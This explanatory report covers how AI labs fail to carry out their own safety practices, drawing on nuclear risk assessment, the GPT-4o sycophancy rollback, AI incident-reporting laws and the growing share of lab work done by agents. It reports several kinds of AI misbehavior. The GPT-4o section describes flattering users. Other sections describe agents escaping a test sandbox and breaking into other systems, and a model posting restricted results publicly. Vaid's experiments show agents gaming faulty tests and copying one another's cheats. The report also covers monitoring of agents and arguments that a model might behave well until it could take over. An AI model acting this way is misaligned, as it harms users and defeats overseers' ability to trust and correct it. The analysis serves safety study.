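Deciding on a limit before doing the calculation also helps. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to the former ExxonMobil engineer at MIRI, Arthur Compton decided in advance to leave the project if the chance was above 3 in a million. The physicists could show that the chance was below this limit because they understood the physics well enough to calculate it. A lab relying on experience alone would need about a million releases without a catastrophe to show the same.

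### Adapting nuclear risk assessment to AI

Joe Rogero, who wrote that criticism with Collman and Brewer, also worked on a remedy, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the nuclear industry's method, which combines the known failure rates of separate parts. A neural network has no such parts, and a model's failure rate may change as it becomes more capable because it can find new ways for things to go wrong.

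In their version, assessors trace paths from a model's abilities, knowledge and access to harm in the wider world. For each path, they choose broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide, for the likelihood and severity of the harm, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The broad bands reflect how little anyone knows, but the uncertainties multiply. If an assessor knows three of the four conditions in the chain only to within a factor of ten each, the highest and lowest estimates of the total risk could differ by a factor of 1,000.

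The older method still suits part of the problem. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that engineers can analyze ordinary software by its parts, and a lab's filters, monitors, permission systems and approval steps are mostly ordinary software. A lab could therefore estimate P(error) and P(unnoticed) from its own records and tests, and use the broad bands only for whether the model is dangerous and whether people could recover.

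A lab could check those estimates without waiting for a catastrophe. When an American nuclear plant reports a serious fault, the NRC can calculate how likely that fault was to lead to core damage, given the safeguards that were still working. A lab could do the same after each incident by recording which of the four conditions held and what prevented the rest. In Anthropic's case, the break-ins went unnoticed for up to three months, and they stayed small largely because the models' only goal was to get the answer to an exercise.

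## Whether releasing models in stages makes mistakes recoverable

Anthropic's break-ins stayed small, so the company had a chance to correct what went wrong. Iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successively stronger models and correcting the faults found in use, is meant to create such chances. If it works, labs will learn from execution failures while models are still weak, and will make fewer of them by the time a model could do irreversible harm.

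### OpenAI's argument for learning from use

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025), OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly, when AI systems went from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers can prepare only by treating today's weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it at first declined to release GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. In that case, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

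OpenAI gives two main reasons for releasing models gradually. Theory and laboratory tests can't predict every problem, so developers need to see how people use and abuse a model in practice. Gradual releases also give society time to adapt. OpenAI admits that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a future model is too dangerous for general release, the company may limit it to trusted users or a sealed environment, or release only tools the model has made.

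Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the document favors releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). NASA's managers had put the same burden of proof on the engineers who wanted to delay Challenger's launch.

For a lab to recover from a mistake, five conditions have to hold:

1. Somebody notices the error.
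2. The lab finds its cause.
3. People can undo the harm.
4. The fix still works on stronger models.
5. The lab has time to apply the fix before the next release.

If each condition had a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, a lab would recover from 59% of its errors. The last condition gets harder to meet as releases speed up. A lab that needs five months to find and fix a fault, but releases a model every two months, will release two more models with the same fault.

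### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's best-documented recovery from a mistake involved an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

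OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. Automated tests looked good, as did an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

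*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a harsher account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and staff had set up a channel to discuss the problem. The version that won the A/B test also made people more likely to return each day, a measure OpenAI tracked closely. A method for catching the fault existed, since Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was working on its own test but had not yet made it part of the release process. Whoever approved the update knew about the testers' doubts, so the release was partly a knowing gamble and partly an execution failure.

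Users exposed the fault almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

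OpenAI also found a likely cause quickly. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Perrow's theory would predict this kind of trouble, because testing each change alone couldn't reveal how they would interact, and although OpenAI did test the combined model, it didn't test for sycophancy.

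The five-day recovery was incomplete because the version that OpenAI restored, which dated from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman had admitted in a post quoted by VentureBeat (2025) that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose the March version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

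There had been warnings about the March version too. That month, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But the staff who investigated misuse were looking for things like fraud and foreign influence operations, and nobody was searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to the hospital, and three died. The cases don't prove that ChatGPT caused the crises, and they weren't confined to the April update, but they do show that harm to users can persist after a company restores an earlier model.

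OpenAI changed its release process. It promised to block a launch over behavior such as deception or sycophancy, even if testers' impressions were the only evidence. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. In August, more than three months after the withdrawal, it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Outside psychiatrists judged GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

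OpenAI restored access to the old model, GPT-4o, after paying subscribers complained about losing it, and didn't retire it from ChatGPT until February 13, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competition was fiercer than ever. A fix that works may therefore not last if it makes the product less popular.

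The obvious fault in the April version met the first two conditions within days, while the subtler one in the March version took months to correct. The new rule about listening to testers covered only launches, so it didn't apply in June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff recognized that agents were misbehaving in an internal evaluation and let it continue.

### When the next error could be the last

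OpenAI could recover from mistakes with GPT-4o because it could withdraw the model. La Porte and Consolini, who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, described organizations that must avoid error "lest the next error be the last trial". Air traffic controllers, for example, can't rely on collisions to learn how far apart to keep planes. A lab would be in the same position if an AI model could cause a disaster the first time its safeguards failed.

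Yudkowsky argues that a lab will at some point run a model that could overpower people if it tried. He calls this the first critical try, because if the model is misaligned, nobody will be able to correct it afterward. All the earlier evidence will have come from models that couldn't have overpowered people, so developers could have fixed every fault they saw and still not know how a model behaves when it can. His argument concerns the third and fourth conditions, whether people can undo the harm and whether old fixes work on the new model.

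John Wentworth is more worried about the first condition, because some faults don't show up in testing or use. He imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that someone could build in a garage. The design works perfectly and people share it around the world, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. More tests would only confirm that it produces electricity.

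He also points out that training a model to satisfy people removes only the faults they can see. GPT-4o is a small example. OpenAI partly relied on users' approval to reward the model in training, test it and justify its release, so a model that flattered people convincingly would have scored well at every stage. OpenAI caught the April version because its flattery was crude enough to annoy people, but the March version was subtle enough to stay in use.

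### What gradual progress and near-misses can teach

OpenAI's main reply is that capability rises gradually. A model just short of being able to overpower people should resemble the next one, so developers could learn from its faults. It might even make a clumsy attempt to overpower people and fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment. They were capable enough to break into another company but not to cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI learned a good deal from the breach.

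Releasing models in stages makes Yudkowsky's critical try less uncertain, but doesn't remove it. A model's ability could grow smoothly while the consequences of misalignment changed abruptly, just as a burglar who works out a safe's combination one number at a time makes steady progress but can't take anything until the last number.

Behavior can also change between models. When OpenAI tested its model for long tasks internally, staff found that it often kept looking for ways around a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. Tests designed for the earlier models had missed this behavior, so the lessons from those models had not carried over completely.

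A better reply to La Porte and Consolini is that high-reliability organizations can learn from near-misses without causing accidents. Wei and Heim define near-misses as events that could have caused harm but didn't. When two planes pass too close, controllers can learn much of what they would have learned from a collision, without anyone being killed.

Labs can deliberately create chances for near-misses by first giving a new model to a few closely monitored users. Before restoring access to the long-task model, OpenAI recreated some of the situations in which it had misbehaved, with new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after access resumed. All five conditions appear to have held, at least for the faults that staff noticed.

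Even this trial had an effect that OpenAI couldn't reverse. The model had instructions to share the results of a research exercise only inside the company, but it posted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries in a public competition, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, cited the model's work. Nobody was hurt, and the research was useful, but a model could publish something dangerous in the same way.

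Labs can also learn more from near-misses about some dangers than others. A model that is careless or too persistent will probably show that fault while it is still weak. As Karnofsky acknowledged, a model that wanted power and understood its situation might behave well until it could succeed. Labs would then have no near-misses to study. Iterative deployment is therefore a good way to correct visible faults in models that a lab can withdraw, but nobody has evidence that it would work for the first model a lab can't withdraw. A lab could decide in advance which abilities would make correction after release too risky, and require positive evidence of safety before running a model that has them.

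### Whether labs learn from one another

A lab that could learn from its competitors' mistakes would need to make fewer of its own. Publishing research is not always enough to prevent mistakes. OpenAI released a model without a test for sycophancy three years after Anthropic had developed one, and three labs accidentally graded the chain of thought after OpenAI had shown why they shouldn't. News of an incident can have more effect, as when the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to look for its own break-ins.

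Aviation spreads such news through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports of safety problems from pilots, controllers and others. The FAA, which regulates airlines, chose to have the system run by NASA, which does not regulate them. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting, because NASA can keep reporters anonymous and offer them some protection from liability. NASA removes identifying details and puts reports in a public database, so an airline can learn from a competitor's near-miss.

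Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine industries and found that few combine teaching safety lessons with punishing those responsible, because people who fear a fine may not report. A regulator may also be reluctant to ask for reports that could make it look bad. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two purposes.

California and the European Union instead require companies to report to public authorities. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces its reporting rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details for companies that sign it. The Future of Life Institute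 (2025) summarizes what the code requires:

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Contents | Date, reason the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Timeline, harm, chain of events, the model's role, root cause, corrective actions |
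| Follow-up | Optional amended report | Updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

The European form is much better for learning from incidents because it includes questions about the cause and the remedy. A company could fill in California's form without explaining why the incident happened.

California's law also leaves out most near-misses. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers dangerously deceptive behavior by a model, but only outside an evaluation, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A state official told a legislative hearing in August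 2026 that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold".

Other labs couldn't have read a report on the breach anyway. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. It allows officials to share them with other parts of government but doesn't provide for sharing them with other developers. The state must produce a yearly summary with names removed, but only from January 1, 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

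Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the European rules on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. OpenAI has filed a report about the German wiki that its agents took over, but TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to meet. The European code sets deadlines for reporting cybersecurity breaches and serious harm, and the wiki incident had no demonstrated victim. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The law doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident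 must be before a company has to report it.

Unreleased models are another gap. The relevant duties in the AI Act begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never released. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that companies had to report that breach but may not have to report future ones. This matters for iterative deployment because learning from a fault does the least damage when a lab finds it before release. By late November, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, so regulators may learn more than companies have formally reported.

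Both systems are new, and lawmakers can still change them. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to carry out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say California must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so a weak definition of these incidents could spread. OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California in August 2026 to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for incidents such as breaking into computer systems. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes the head of an AI control company, who warns that the cost of complying could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but thinks the safeguards may be necessary.

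Monitoring would help each lab notice its own errors, but competitors would still need a way to hear about them. Governments could add a channel for reporting near-misses, including those in unreleased models. A body with no power to fine companies could run the channel and publish the causes. That body would have to withhold details that could help attackers, but it could still have told other labs in July 2026 to check whether their test environments really had no internet access.

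## What changes when AI agents do most of a lab's work

Reporting systems depend on people at a lab noticing errors and finding their causes. But AI agents now do much of the work where those errors arise, and some of the checking. This could make execution failures more or less common, and there is evidence for both.

### How much of the work agents do

Before February 2025, Anthropic's Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its systems. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that the company's IPO prospectus gives a figure of over 90% for September. Each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The prospectus doesn't define a contribution. Anthropic has said that counting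 lines of code overstates productivity, but reviewers have to read the code whether or not it is useful.

Anthropic also estimates that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development work and collaborated with people on more than 90%, but did none of it fully autonomously (KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and had Claude rate how far AI had automated them. Those ratings could be wrong, but errors are unlikely to explain such a large increase from February, when Claude led under 1% of the work.

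METR, the evaluator with staff inside Anthropic, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the central estimate is right, the models now improve as much while a fault goes unnoticed for three months as they used to in six.

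### Why people may catch fewer errors

In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, said he had submitted 22 code changes in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). A person who spent half an hour reviewing each of those 49 changes would need more than 24 hours. By June, human review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

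People also see very little of what the agents do. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened each action beforehand and blocked more than 21,000 that month, or about one in 47,000. A second monitor examined completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, IT之家 reports, but only the 50 or so with the highest priority went to a person. If the software ranks serious transcripts too low, reviewers may never find out.

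People tend to check less carefully when a system is usually right, which researchers call automation bias. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) collects measurements of this from medicine and aviation. In one experiment, doctors in training interpreted 57% of heart recordings correctly without a computer aid, but only 48% with one that the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate. In cockpit simulations, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying they wouldn't.

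A larger trial with clinicians in 13 US states also measured the benefits. Accurate AI raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations barely helped, and accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when the biased AI explained its answers. Based on these figures, relying on the AI can be sensible, because clinicians would gain on average unless it was biased more than about 20% to 28% of the time. But we can learn little from an average about the rare, serious faults that matter most at a lab.

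None of these studies measured people reviewing code at a lab, and most of the research concerns decisions made in seconds or minutes. Stein expects slower work to reduce the pressure to accept an answer, but also expects people to get used to a reliable tool over months and lose the skills needed to check it. Adding reviewers may not solve this, since teams in one experiment did no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag.

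Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often over the past year, and considers this evidence that Claude's code works. That may be correct, but the same trend would appear if people were checking less carefully. Planting known faults in code sent for review would help show whether reviewers are still checking carefully. It might also help them improve, because Stein reports that pilots learn more from practicing with deliberate automation failures than from warnings that failures are possible.

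Agents can also change how errors are distributed. Suppose a lab needs 100 graders, and each has a 1% chance of accidentally reading the chain of thought. If 100 people write them independently, on average one will be faulty, and there will almost never be more than five. If copies of one model write them all and always make the same mistakes, there will usually be no faulty graders, but 1% of the time all 100 will be faulty. Having all 100 faulty is much worse, although inspecting any one of them could reveal the problem.

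Redwood Research expects mistakes like accidental grading to become more likely as labs delegate more development to AIs. It argues that current models mainly try to do well in ways that training might check, so they seem likely to miss a fault unless someone thinks to ask them to look for it.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents that share their work can also pick up bad practices from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with a total of 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

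Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer and so rejected every correct solution. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

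Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round, which marked code that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. NASA's managers took years to accept damaged O-rings, but seeing one accepted cheat was enough to change what these agents did in the next round.

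A third of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When he gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. A lab could therefore weaken an explicit rule just by describing how its automatic check works.

Rejecting a cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and that they can see a working method in the code. Warnings from an honest agent were most useful before the system accepted anything. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% cheated if it was labeled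 accepted.

How long the habit lasted depended on the setup. In a single conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A lab might therefore limit the spread by starting each task with a fresh agent.

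The study is good evidence that how a model behaves when working alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. It doesn't show how often this happens at real labs. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The 94% also comes from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the results may depend heavily on the setup.

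OpenAI's agents also shared methods on their message board before and during the Hugging Face breach. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. It isn't yet clear how much the agents influenced each other's behavior.

### What agents can check that people can't

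Agents could also prevent many execution failures, since they can check far more work than people can. A person would need to read at least 30,000 random episodes to have a good chance of finding the smallest grading error that Anthropic disclosed. At a minute each, that would take 500 hours, and the person would get tired and start missing things. Agents could inspect every episode in every run. OpenAI's automated scan has already found graded reasoning that its staff had missed.

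An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is impressive because Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs. But by the company's account, those engineers had written the code themselves, and Claude now writes most of the company's code. Claude might miss more of its own mistakes than of theirs. Anthropic also doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

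Agents can also help a lab find and fix problems. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the one responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days. In April 2026, Claude also made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so the lab would probably never have done the work otherwise.

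An agent can also carry out every step of a long procedure, while people sometimes skip steps, as some nuclear operators did in simulators. But many of the agents in Vaid's experiments broke a clear rule. If a step must happen every time, such as removing the chain of thought before grading, having ordinary software do it is safer than telling an agent to.

### When automated checking lowers the error rate

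An automated check helps most when it makes different mistakes from whoever did the work. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes a month and 100 of them contain a serious fault. People have time to read a random tenth of the changes, and they catch 80% of the faults in those. The table shows how many faults would get through if the lab added different automated checkers. The numbers are invented, except for the one-third detection rate in the second and third rows, which comes from Anthropic's analysis.

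| Who checks the changes | Faults that get through |
|---|---|
| People only | 92 |
| People, plus a checker that catches a third of all faults | 61 |
| The same, but people trust the checker and catch only 50% | 63 |
| A checker that shares the agents' blind spots and catches 5%, with no people | 95 |
| An exact test that catches 95%, with no people | 5 |

In this example, overreliance does little harm because people were reading so few of the changes. The lab does worse than before only if it replaces people with a checker that misses the same faults as the agents. But the example treats all faults as equally important. If people were reading the most dangerous changes rather than a random sample, their inattention would matter much more.

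A checker can sometimes be the same model as the agents it checks. Vaid's AI reviewer ran on the same model as its agents and still rejected nearly every cheat, probably because code written to return one particular answer is easy to recognize. A fault caused by a misunderstanding that the checker and agents share would be harder for it to detect. A lab can test this by giving the checker examples of faults its agents have made.

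Automated checking also works better when the task has a testable answer. Agents have written formal versions of very long mathematical proofs, and proof-checking software can verify each step however persuasive or confusing the argument is. Software can also test some of a lab's safety requirements exactly, such as whether the reward depends on a model's reasoning, but no comparable test can establish that a model is safe to release.

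A precise score can still be misleading. Anthropic had a team of agents work on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which the score hadn't measured.

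The test itself also has to be right. The cheating in Vaid's experiments spread most when an automatic check accepted code for passing a faulty test. Similarly, a flawed check accepted false proofs from a group of 100 Google DeepMind research agents, and the proofs spread through a shared library (The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*). About 24% of the agents objected in some way, tbreak reports, but they could not stop it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. When he added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, copying fell only from 96% to 68%, so it is much better to get the check right the first time. Labs that are short of human reviewers could have them examine the tests before the agents' code, because one faulty test can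 let through thousands of bad changes.
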